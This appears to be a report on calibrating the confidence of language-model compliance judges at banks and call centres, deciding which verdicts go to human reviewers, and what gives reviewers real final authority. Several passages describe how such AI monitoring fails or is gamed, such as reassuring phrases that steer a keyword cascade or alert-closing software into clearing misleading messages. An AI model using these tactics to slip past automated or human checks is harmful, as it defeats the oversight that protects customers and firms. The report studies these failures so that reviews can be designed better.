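Suppose two judges each check 100 calls and get 80 right. Judge A gives every verdict 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor find the 20 wrong verdicts, because it is the same for all 100. Judge B gives 99% to its 80 correct verdicts and 95% to its 20 wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 98%, but a supervisor who rechecks its 20 least confident verdicts will find every mistake.

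A calibrated judge can still be useless. If 2% of calls break a rule, software that clears every call with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never catches a violation.

Real systems can also rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision model, which chooses from fixed options and gives a probability for each, but writes no text. One task was finding eight types of unfair clause in online terms of service. Given one clause of a certain type and one that wasn't, Jev gave the clause of that type the higher probability about 99% of the time. But it gave too many harmless clauses a probability above 50%, so its F1 was only 0.50 when everything above 50% was counted as unfair. Using 1,000 labelled examples to choose better cut-offs raised F1 to 0.75 without changing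 the model.

Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the verdicts into bands by confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in band b and N is the total. The table works this out for 1,000 invented verdicts.

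| Confidence band | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 600 | 95% | 90% | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 70% | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.07, which means confidence differs from accuracy by 7 percentage points on average. The gap between overall average confidence (87%) and overall accuracy (82%) is only 5 points, because the judge is underconfident in the lowest band, which offsets some of its overconfidence elsewhere.

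A model's overall ECE doesn't show whether its errors fall mostly on people who broke the rules or people who followed them. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested content moderation models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.37 overall, but 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items and was usually confident about it. A firm that tests a judge mostly on violations could measure a low ECE and then deploy the judge on calls that are nearly all compliant, where its confidence may be much less reliable.

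### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence number is to ask the model for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that current models are too confident on average, especially on hard tasks, and not confident enough on the easiest. If that holds for compliance, a model judging compliance will tend to be too confident about principles and perhaps too cautious about bright-line rules. Choosing the most accurate model doesn't solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

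Models also favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it was their own than when it came from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence made the models noticeably less overconfident. A firm could do the same with a model's verdict, though this would take a second request.

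A warning in the prompt can also improve calibration. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten models check whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. Some prompts warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue both sides before answering. These prompts lowered calibration error for all ten models, including from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. Almost all of the improvement came from the warning, since arguing both sides had little effect on calibration by itself.

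Software can also read confidence from the model's internal calculations. Before a model outputs a word, it computes a probability for every word that could come next, so the probability of "violation" can serve as the confidence in that verdict. Hu found that six general-purpose models were all overconfident by this measure, and that each was better calibrated when it stated its confidence on the prompt's 1-to-10 scale. These were fairly small open models. Firms often can't get the probabilities from large commercial models. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them only for some models and settings.

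*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly calibrated by another. A vendor's claim of calibrated confidence therefore means little unless the vendor says which measure it tested.

Decision models return probabilities, and these can closely match how often the models are right. On 22 sets of multiple-choice questions, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was just 0.028. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to judge AI-written answers. It was right on 55% of the items where its confidence was below 60%, and on 98% of those where its confidence was 100%. But when it had to spot false statements in long answers without a source to check them against, it was right only about 54% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. GPT-5.4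 was right 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 96%. A compliance judge could also be overconfident when the evidence for a verdict isn't in the transcript.

Another approach is to run the judge many times and count how often it gives the same verdict. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Compliance questions are mostly easier, and the models tested date from 2025, so newer models judging compliance should be wrong much less often. But the same problem would remain, because a model that misreads a rule will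 probably misread it on every run.

Finally, a firm can train a separate model to predict when the judge is wrong, which requires cases that people have labelled. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) takes this approach to content moderation. As Hu describes it, the predictor combines token probabilities, stated confidence and a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Ding's results give some reason to combine signals. On 50 science questions, a simple average of three signals had an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.30 to 0.39 for the individual signals. However, the average was no better than agreement alone at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and 50 questions are too few to be conclusive.

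### Twenty-two models on real contact-centre calls

The most relevant test for call centres comes from Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software. In November 2026, *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN) compared nine decision models with thirteen ordinary language models on Dialpad's own data. Two of the tasks closely match a compliance judge's work. The models answered 1,036 yes-or-no questions about whether a call met a service-quality criterion, and 2,938 questions about whether the agent took a required step, such as verifying the caller's identity. The models received no examples.

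| Model | Type | Quality criteria | Required steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Language model | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Clef | Decision model | 87.5% | 84.8% |
| OpenJev | Decision model | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Jev | Decision model | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Language model | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Language model | 73.0% | 74.7% |

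The best results were 88.1% on quality criteria and 87.5% on required steps, and several very different models came close to them. That may be partly because the labels come from Dialpad's stored records, with no documentation of how they were produced, so some of the models' errors could be errors in the labels. The study also did not test the large companies' most expensive models on these tasks.

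Confidence helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones. When Jev, OpenJev and Clef gave a verdict a probability of 0.9 or more, it was right 91% to 96% of the time on these two tasks, so 40 to 90 out of 1,000 such verdicts would be wrong. This accuracy is clearly better than their overall accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the models are well calibrated. If most of these verdicts had a probability of 0.99, a model that was right 91% of the time would be overconfident.

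A probability of 0.9 also meant different things on different tasks. When the models had to pick the outcome of a call from 30 options, four of the decision models gave only 14% to 28% of their answers a probability of at least 0.9. A fifth, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, did so for 44% of its answers, but only 75% of those were correct.

Most of the decision models also rarely chose "no answer" when it was correct. On a task about what a customer wanted, eight of the nine recognised only 6% to 27% of the requests that matched none of the options, while Gemini Decision 1 recognised 87%. Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 14 wrong answers on this task, and in 12 of them it had picked an option for a request that fitted none. Similarly, when none of three help articles answered a customer's question, Jev, OpenJev and Clef recognised this in only 26% to 49% of cases.

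Laskar and colleagues didn't test this on the compliance questions, which allowed only "yes" or "no". If an agent verified a caller through a keypad and the transcript didn't record it, a judge that has to answer "yes" or "no" may give a confident verdict with no evidence either way. Adding a "can't tell" option might not help much if the model rarely chooses it.

### Correcting confidence with labelled cases

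A firm can improve a judge's confidence without changing the judge, by comparing past scores with the correct answers and adjusting new scores accordingly. A common method is Platt scaling, which converts a raw score r into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ar + b))

The firm chooses a and b so that the resulting probabilities fit a set of labelled cases as closely as possible. Suppose a judge scores how likely a promotion is to comply, and nearly all its scores are 0.01 or 0.99. With a = 4 and b = −2.2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.10. These less extreme probabilities would be right for a judge that is often wrong when its scores are close to 0 or 1.

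Sarkar applied this method to the judge that read crypto promotions. Its raw scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, and its ECE was between 0.22 and 0.27. After Sarkar fitted the formula on only 20 promotions, the ECE on the others fell to 0.04 for "fair, clear and not misleading" and 0.10 for the Consumer Duty. But each principle had only about 40 test promotions. Sarkar alone had also decided the correct answers, so the adjusted scores estimate only the probability that Sarkar would agree.

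A simpler correction, temperature scaling, uses a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%. With one temperature per model, Hu cut the ECE of the moderation models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This didn't change any verdict or the order of the cases from least to most confident. Llama 3.1 8B would therefore still flag 85% of harmless content, but with less confidence.

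### When the correction stops working

A correction fits the cases used to make it, and it can fail when violations become rarer. Suppose a firm fits one on a test set in which half of the calls break a rule. Flags with an adjusted confidence of 90% are then right nine times out of ten, which is odds of 9 to 1. On live calls only 2% break the rule, so the odds that a call is a violation before the judge has looked at it are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. If the judge otherwise behaves as it did in the test, the odds for the flag also have to be divided by 49:

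9/1 × 1/49 = 9/49

Only 9 of 58 such flags, about 16%, would be right. A firm that knows how common violations are can make this adjustment itself.

Deußer and colleagues saw the effect of rarity in Jev's answers. When they asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 21%, but the correct answer was "yes" only 4% of the time. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested an unnamed decision model on 142,658 online comments and compared its probabilities with the share of people who had called each comment toxic. The ECE was 0.25 on the full set, which had extra disputed comments, and 0.33 on an ordinary sample. Fitting a correction reduced the ECE on the ordinary sample to 0.13, so the model's confidence was still off by an average of 13 points.

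Different rules can also need opposite corrections. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for Jev on three judging tasks, using a few dozen labelled cases for each. The best temperature was 0.65 for choosing between two ordinary chatbot replies, 2.15 for harder pairs with an objectively correct answer, and 4.45 for checking answers against evidence. So Jev needed more confidence on the first task and less on the other two. Even on new cases from the same task, the correction improved the probabilities only for checking evidence and made them worse for the other two. These results suggest that Sarkar's success with 20 cases was a little lucky, and that a firm should test a correction separately for each scorecard question, on cases it didn't use for fitting.

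The same problem arises when a firm rewrites a rule. Suppose the bank stops accepting a date of birth as proof of identity. A judge that depends little on the rule's text may keep passing agents who ask only for a date of birth. The old correction would still convert its scores to, say, 95% confidence, even though all of those verdicts would now be wrong.

Upgrading to a new version of the model can also make the correction less reliable. With Hsiao's prompt, which includes a warning and a request to argue both sides, GPT-4.1 had a calibration error of 4.4%, while the newer GPT-5.4 had 9.1%. The prompt also lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points in older models but raised it slightly in newer ones. A correction that relies on token probabilities may stop working altogether, as it would have for a firm that upgraded from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro.

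### Gaps between model scores and human scores

Some firms use scores instead of verdicts and correct them in a similar way, by matching them to human graders' scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) shows how far apart the two sets of scores can be, comparing GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human graders on 242 customer-service conversations in retail and telecoms. The agents in these conversations were machines, so the results don't show how the models would grade people.

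In telecoms, humans gave scores about three to six times as high as the models did on two measures of safety. But they gave lower scores than the models on whether the agent achieved the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error, averaging 0.05, compared with 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and 0.32 for GPT-5. Scaling up all the models' scores would therefore narrow the gap on safety but widen it on achieving the goal, and scaling them down would do the reverse.

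A separate correction for each measure might work in retail, where measures that the humans scored high also tended to get high scores from the models. The correlations were 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. In telecoms they were only 0.30 and 0.59. These figures compare averages on ten measures, not individual conversations, so they may overstate the agreement in retail.

Singh and colleagues trace part of the safety gap to the wording of the grading instructions. When a customer had a locked SIM card, the safe and correct action was to transfer the call to a person. The models sometimes credited the agent for the transfer and sometimes marked it down for not finishing the task.

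The human scores were not always consistent either. The graders counted how many turns an agent needed to recover from an error, and in one set of telecoms conversations their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. If a firm matched its model to one of these graders, the model's counts would still differ from those of the other two.

### Unsure of the facts or unsure of the rule

A judge's confidence score doesn't show whether it is unsure about what happened or about what the rule means. Suppose it gives 60% confidence to a verdict on the agent who changed a billing address. The transcript may be garbled where the agent asked for a date of birth, in which case someone should listen to the recording. Or the transcript may be clear, but the policy doesn't specify whether a date of birth is enough, in which case the compliance department has to decide.

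A model can also be highly confident when people disagree about the rule. Yadav's decision model gave a comment a 96% probability of being toxic when only 40% of the human raters had called it toxic. Across all the comments, its confidence had almost no relation to how much people disagreed (a correlation of −0.04). Running the model again didn't reveal the disagreement, because its answers barely changed.

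Yadav got a better signal of human disagreement by also asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult. When the model was uncertain about several of them, people tended to disagree about the comment (a correlation of 0.60). But the model's plain confidence was better for identifying which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes. The narrower questions didn't help with models built specifically for moderation, whose confidence already reflected human disagreement. People may also have disagreed about how to read a sarcastic comment rather than about what "toxic" means.

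*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) proposes measuring the ambiguity of the rule itself by showing a varied group of raters a policy and a set of realistic cases, and asking whether the policy permits each one. The more the raters disagree, the more ambiguous the policy is for those cases. This method distinguished the clear policies from the disputed ones in a dataset built to include both, but asking a language model to rate the ambiguity directly did not.

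Careful drafting reduces ambiguity in rules but can't remove it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even precise rules become ambiguous when someone applies them to new situations. Asking a model what a disputed term means doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that anyone who asks this is assuming there is one correct answer.

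The bank could ask its judge model whether the agent requested a date of birth, and separately whether a date of birth satisfies the policy. Labelled calls can show how far to trust the model's confidence on the first question. On the second, a confidence of 95% only measures how strongly the model favours one reading of the policy, and the compliance department may have meant the other.

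## Which cases should go to a person

A bank with reliable confidence scores still has to decide which verdicts to act on automatically and which to send to a reviewer. That depends on how the harm from each kind of mistake compares with the time a review takes. A wrong flag harms an agent and takes up a manager's time, and a missed violation can lead to a fine, while a review takes a few minutes.

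### Three costs and two thresholds

Suppose a wrong flag costs the bank 50, a missed violation 500 and a human review 5. The judge estimates the probability p that the agent broke the rule, and the bank has three options.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Clear the case | 500p |
| Flag it without review | 50(1 − p) |
| Send it to a person | 5 |

Clearing a case is cheaper than reviewing it when 500p is less than 5, which means p is below 1%. Flagging it is cheaper when 50(1 − p) is less than 5, which means p is above 90%. Cases in between should go to a person. In general, if a wrong flag costs F, a missed violation M and a review R, the bank should clear cases when p is below R/M and flag them automatically when p is above 1 − R/F.

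The judge therefore has to be 99% sure to clear a call but only 90% sure to flag one, because a missed violation costs ten times as much as a wrong flag. A single cut-off, such as reviewing every verdict below 95% confidence, would send some flags to reviewers unnecessarily. It would also clear calls with up to a 5% chance of a violation, at an expected cost of up to 25 each.

If the bank has too few reviewers, it should start with the cases near 9% rather than those closest to 50%. At about 9%, clearing and flagging each have an expected cost of about 45, so a review saves the most there. At 50%, flagging is the cheaper choice, with an expected cost of 25. If a review cost more than 45, no case would be worth reviewing.

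The bank chooses these numbers to reflect its own costs, and it may not have counted the cost to an agent who loses a bonus over a wrong flag. If counting that raised the cost of a wrong flag from 50 to 500, the bank could flag without review only above 99%.

### When the probability or the reviewer is wrong

The thresholds assume that the judge's probabilities are calibrated. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar threshold for a model with one error cost. It proves that a constant bias in the model's probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

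Suppose the judge gives each of 1,000 calls a 0.5% probability of a violation, but agents broke the rule on 3% of them. Clearing all 1,000 would miss 30 violations and cost 15,000, while reviewing them all would cost 5,000. Overconfident flags also cost money. In the earlier example of a judge tuned on a test set full of violations, flags with 90% confidence were right only 16% of the time on live calls. Each would cost the bank about 42 on average if nobody reviewed it.

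The thresholds also assume that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers wrongly clear 10% of violations and wrongly confirm 10% of bad flags, the expected cost of a review rises from 5 to:

5 + 0.1 × 500p + 0.1 × 50(1 − p) = 10 + 45p

Clearing cases below about 2.2% and flagging those above about 42% is now cheaper than reviewing them, so the range worth reviewing is less than half as wide as before. A reviewer who accepts whatever the model suggests costs 5 per case and corrects nothing. A reviewer who learned the rule from the same faulty guidance as the model will misread it the same way, however carefully they listen to the call.

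### Which errors nobody sees

Firms can choose cases for review in several ways, and each leaves different errors undiscovered.

| Design | What a person reads | Errors no person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | All flags | All missed violations |
| Review uncertain cases | Cases between the two thresholds | Confident errors, both wrong flags and missed violations |
| Cheap filter, stronger model, then a person | Cases that both stages pass on | Confident errors at either stage |
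| Refer by type of rule or severity | All cases of the chosen types | Errors on other rules, and cases sorted into the wrong type |
| Refer at random | A fixed share of all cases | Most errors, but no one kind more than another |

In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, the judge wrongly flagged 49 calls and missed 4 of the 20 violations. With no review, those errors cost 4,450. Reviewing all 65 flags costs 325 and removes the wrong ones, but the 4 missed violations still cost 2,000, for a total of 2,325.

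Now suppose the judge also gives calibrated probabilities of a violation. It clears 800 calls below 1%, including one violation, and flags 13 calls above 90%, one of them wrongly. Reviewers read the other 187. The reviews cost 935 and the two remaining errors cost 550, for a total of 1,485. Reviewers do almost three times as much work as when they read only the flags, but the total cost falls by more than a third.

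The one agent whom the judge wrongly flagged with high confidence still gets no review. Reviewing the 13 confident flags as well would cost 65 and save 50, so for a net cost of 15 the bank could have a person read every flagged case. The cost is low because violations are rare, so there are few confident flags.

Referral by severity follows from the same cost rule. If missing a case of money laundering costs 50,000, the judge should clear a case only when the probability of a violation is below 0.01%, and few judges give reliable probabilities that low. It's safer to send every such case to a person, however confident the judge is. Meta plans a version of this, with people in charge of reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts. But if people read only the cases the judge flags under a severe rule, they won't see the violations it missed.

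Referral by type can also catch misreadings to which the judge assigns high confidence, which referral by confidence can't. If the bank doubts how its judge interprets the identity rule, it can have people review every call in which the agent asked only for a date of birth, including those to which the judge assigned 99% confidence.

Random referral finds few errors. If reviewers read 50 of the 1,000 calls at random, they can expect to find two or three of the 53 errors, and they have about an 81% chance of finding none of the missed violations. Random referral is mainly useful for estimating how many errors there are.

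### A confident mistake at the first stage

A cheap filter saves money only on the cases it settles by itself, and nobody checks those later. Sarkar tested such a filter on the invented crypto promotions. First, a program counted keywords and gave each promotion a score between 0 and 1. Promotions that scored from 0.4 to 0.6 went to the language model, and the program's verdict was final for the rest.

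The keyword program passed 89% of the ordinary promotions to the language model. Across both principles, the cascade was right about 80% of the time, compared with 85% for the language model alone. But on misleading promotions with reassuring phrases added, the cascade got every case wrong under the "fair, clear and not misleading" principle, while the language model alone got 92% right. The keyword program had counted the phrases as evidence of compliance and scored the promotions outside the uncertain range, so they never reached the model and wouldn't have reached a human reviewer placed after it.

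There were only about 13 of these promotions, and Sarkar had added the kind of phrases that the program counts, so 0% is a worst case. But people who want to get past a filter create such cases on purpose. A trader who knows the words in the bank's lexicon can avoid them, and then neither the language model nor a person will see the message.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

The cascade failed because the first stage couldn't detect its own errors. *LLM Performance Predictors*, by a team mostly from the company Zefr, uses a second model to estimate the probability that a content moderation judge's verdict is right. Besides yes and no, the judge can answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", and the second model uses these answers in its estimate. If the estimate is below a cut-off, the case goes to a person. The team chose the cut-off that gave the lowest cost on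 a set of labelled cases.

The researchers used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with nine judge models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. On the texts, the second model beat simpler signals for all seven judges tested. One test used about 900 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong. The best simple signal, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, sent 331 verdicts to people. The second model reduced that number to 148 and the reported cost from $132 to $38.

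These costs make escalation look more profitable than it was. When a reviewer catches a mistake, the paper's formula correctly leaves out the cost of the mistake, but then also subtracts that cost from the total. Trusting all of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts cost $127, or about 85 cents per mistake, and the researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake, or 54 cents. The 331 reviews would have cost about $179, more than all the mistakes combined. The 148 reviews would have cost about $80, and the uncaught mistakes bring the total to roughly $120. So the second model chose cases much better than the simple signal did, but escalation saved little compared with reviewing nothing.

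That is mainly because reviews were expensive relative to mistakes. At the bank, a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong flag and a hundredth as much as a missed violation, so the same improvement in choosing cases would be worth far more.

On the videos, the second model cut escalated cases for GPT-4o-mini from 107 to 80 and lowered the reported cost. For the two Qwen models and the Llama model, it did no better than the best simple signal. Each video test had only about 300 cases and 45 mistakes, so small differences between judges mean little. A firm also needs several hundred labelled verdicts of its own to train a second model like this.

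The researchers propose that firms use the two inconclusive answers differently, sending cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers and using cases the policy doesn't cover to revise it. Leaving these answers out of the second model raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models. This shows that the answers help predict mistakes, but not that the judge gives the right reason for being unsure.

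### Letting the model decide

A firm could instead tell the judge what mistakes and reviews cost and let it choose which cases to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well models make this choice, mainly on four tasks based on recorded decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher.

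The prompt usually included evidence of how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. When the researchers didn't state any costs, the eight models differed greatly in when they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the evidence predicted the outcome correctly in 53% of cases, while GPT-5-nano escalated that often even when the figure was 91%. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. A firm that changes its model could therefore send far more or far fewer cases to people without changing its policy.

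The researchers then told two models that acting on a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. With that weighting, the models should escalate whenever accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often they made the right choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
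| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even in the best condition, where the prompt contained both numbers it needed, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about 13% of the time. Newer models probably do the arithmetic better, and training also helps. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples, it made nearly perfect choices, including on the film task, which wasn't in its training.

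But the trained model still relied on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when a mistake counted as four times as bad as escalating. Comparing a probability with a threshold takes one line of ordinary code, so a firm has little reason to leave that step to a language model. Getting a reliable probability is harder and requires labelled cases.

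### Guaranteeing agreement with people

Labelled cases can also support a statistical guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for judges that predict which of two AI-written answers people prefer. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the judge abstains when its confidence is too low to meet it.

To find the cut-off, the researchers use about 500 cases that people have labelled. They begin with only the most confident verdicts and count how often people disagree with them. The disagreement rate in this sample could be low by luck, so they calculate an upper limit on the true rate. With 3 disagreements in 100 verdicts, for example, the limit is nearly 7%. They then lower the confidence cut-off step by step and stop before the limit exceeds the 10% that the target allows. If the method's conditions hold, the chosen cut-off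 meets the target with at least 90% probability.

Jung and colleagues measured confidence by giving the judge examples of five annotators' choices, one annotator at a time, and averaging its predictions. They also arranged three models in a cascade. Mistral 7B judged first, GPT-3.5 judged the cases Mistral wasn't confident about, and GPT-4 judged the cases neither was confident about. Each model had its own tested cut-off, unlike the keyword program in Sarkar's cascade.

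On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90%, the cascade judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of splits. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the cascade judged 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91% of splits. A firm would have to send the remaining 37% to 44% of cases to people or leave them undecided. People also disagreed with each other more on the cases where the cascade abstained, so it was at least partly picking out cases that people find hard too.

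The guarantee requires that the labelled cases come from the same source as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this requirement by setting the cut-offs on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. Larger differences can make this kind of method fail. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studied a related method on tasks such as extracting names from text. When a cut-off set on one dataset was applied to another, the error rate exceeded the permitted level in 14 of 16 transfers. At a bank, a new product or a rewritten rule could similarly make new cases differ from the labelled ones.

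The method also relies on more confident verdicts being right more often. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this can fail. They repeated the test with newer judge models on four datasets, where the method should have reached 85% agreement in at least 90% of runs. The original method did so in 37% to 91% of runs, depending on the models and data. Training a separate model to estimate confidence raised the range to 43% to 95%, but six of the eight combinations of models and data were still below 90%.

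*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends such guarantees to a method that gives uncertain cases a second kind of evaluation before abstaining. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within the target in every test. But the method requires the judge's internal probabilities, which firms often can't get from commercial models.

A compliance department would also need separate guarantees for flagged and cleared calls, rather than one for all calls. Where violations are rare, software that clears every call would meet a 95% target without finding any. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of cleared calls contain violations, the department would need about 230 labelled calls from the cleared group, none of them containing a violation. Even then, the 1% would be an average, and some types of cleared call could have a much higher rate.

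### Software that closes alerts

Banks can now buy software that closes some compliance alerts without human review. In June 2026, Shield (2026) announced a tool "designed to close compliance alerts autonomously". According to *Shield adds AI agents to AmplifAI compliance suite* (Tarre, 2026), the tool examines the flagged message, its risky language and the surrounding conversation, and closes the alert if it finds no risk. It records its reasons, staff can reopen alerts, and each bank can configure its own quality checks.

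The argument for it is mostly that it would reduce reviewers' workload. Shield says the average financial institution gets about one million initial alerts a year, and fewer than 0.02% of them, or 200, go beyond the first review. It also reports that the tool reduced false positives by 77.3% in customers' evaluations. If that means the tool closes 77.3% of false alerts, it would close about 773,000 a year at such an institution. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take about 37 full-time reviewers. In the survey that Bacudo covered, 41% of firms called limits on budget and staff a highly significant problem. People who read thousands of harmless messages to find one real problem may also stop paying attention, so a shorter queue could improve their decisions.

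The cost rule supports closing many of these alerts. If one alert in 5,000 deserves further action and each review costs 5, finding one such alert costs 25,000, far more than the 500 that a missed violation cost in the earlier example. A missed case of market manipulation could cost a bank much more than 25,000, but the software is supposed to close the least suspicious alerts, and fewer than one in 5,000 of those should deserve further action.

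The main objection is that the 77.3% figure doesn't count real violations that the tool closed. Software that closed every alert would reduce false positives by 100%. If the tool wrongly closed 10 of the 200 serious alerts, they would make up about one in 77,000 of its closures. Staff can reopen an alert only if they have a reason to look at it again.

Alert-closing software also changes who interprets the rule. When a lexicon raises an alert and a person reviews it, the person decides whether the message broke the rule. With the software, a model decides this for most alerts. Compliance staff will notice if the model reads the rule too strictly, because harmless alerts will stay in their queue, but not if it reads the rule too leniently, because it will have closed those alerts. If a language model also raised the alerts, the second model may not be an independent check, because different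 models can interpret an unclear rule the same way.

Traders may also learn what gets an alert closed. Ending a message with "this is all public information" could lead the software to close the alert, just as reassuring phrases swayed the judge of crypto promotions.

A bank could limit these risks by letting the software close only alerts that require no interpretation, such as those for newsletters and duplicate messages. The software could rank the rest by risk and leave the decisions to a person. This would save less work than letting the software close other alerts too. The bank can estimate how much less by checking what share of a few hundred old false alerts required no interpretation.

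## What makes a human's final authority real

Final authority is the power to settle a case, including by overturning the model. A firm can put people into the process without giving any of them that power. For example, a bank may leave its riskiest alerts to a human reviewer. If that reviewer has three minutes, a one-line summary of the policy and a manager who dislikes overturned alerts, they will mostly confirm what the model suggested, and the model may still be making the decisions.

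### Being present, reviewing and settling the case

Suppose the model flags the agent who changed a billing address after asking only for a date of birth. At some banks, a team leader would watch a dashboard of scores and could switch the software off if it malfunctioned, but would probably never hear about this call. Elsewhere, the team leader can review the call and add a comment but can't change the score, so the agent's bonus still depends on the model. A team leader has final authority only if they can decide that a date of birth was enough and that decision removes the flag from the agent's record.

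Final authority depends on five conditions.

| Condition | What it means for this call | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and the full rule | The reviewer has the recording, the whole identity policy and the guidance in the prompt | The reviewer can check only whether the model's summary sounds plausible |
| Time | The reviewer can listen to the call and read the policy | Agreeing with the model is the quickest way through the queue |
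| Competence | The reviewer knows which credentials the bank accepts and why | The reviewer repeats the model's misreading |
| Power to overturn without penalty | The reviewer's decision changes the score, and nobody holds it against them | The reviewer confirms doubtful flags to stay out of trouble |
| Duty to give reasons | The reviewer writes down why a date of birth was or wasn't enough | Nobody can tell a careful decision from a click |

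Reviewers can be penalized unofficially for overturning the model. If a reviewer clears a trader the model flagged, and the trader turns out to have manipulated a market, the reviewer is answerable for the decision. Probably only the trader will object if the reviewer confirms a wrong flag. A reviewer who expects blame for only the first mistake is safest confirming every flag, even with full formal power to overturn them.

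### The argument for giving a person the last word

The case for human final authority has four premises:

1. A flag can cost someone pay, a job or an account.
2. Where a rule is unclear, someone answerable has to settle what it means.
3. A model is not answerable.
4. A reviewer with the last word supplies the answerability that the model lacks.

The premise about harm holds for only some flags. A flag that leads to a short talk with a manager does an agent little harm, so the premise supports human authority over serious consequences, but not over every scorecard question. It also applies to people the judge fails to protect. A user whose harasser the model cleared is harmed too, and may want a person to decide the case just as much as someone who was flagged does.

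The premise about unclear rules rests on the idea that whoever interprets a vague rule partly makes it. If the policy doesn't specify whether a date of birth is enough, the first person to decide sets a requirement for every agent, and the agents can reasonably expect that person to explain it. But a person doesn't have to decide every call, because the compliance department could settle the question once, add the answer to the guidance and let the model apply it. A person is then needed only for cases the guidance doesn't cover, although the model may not recognise them.

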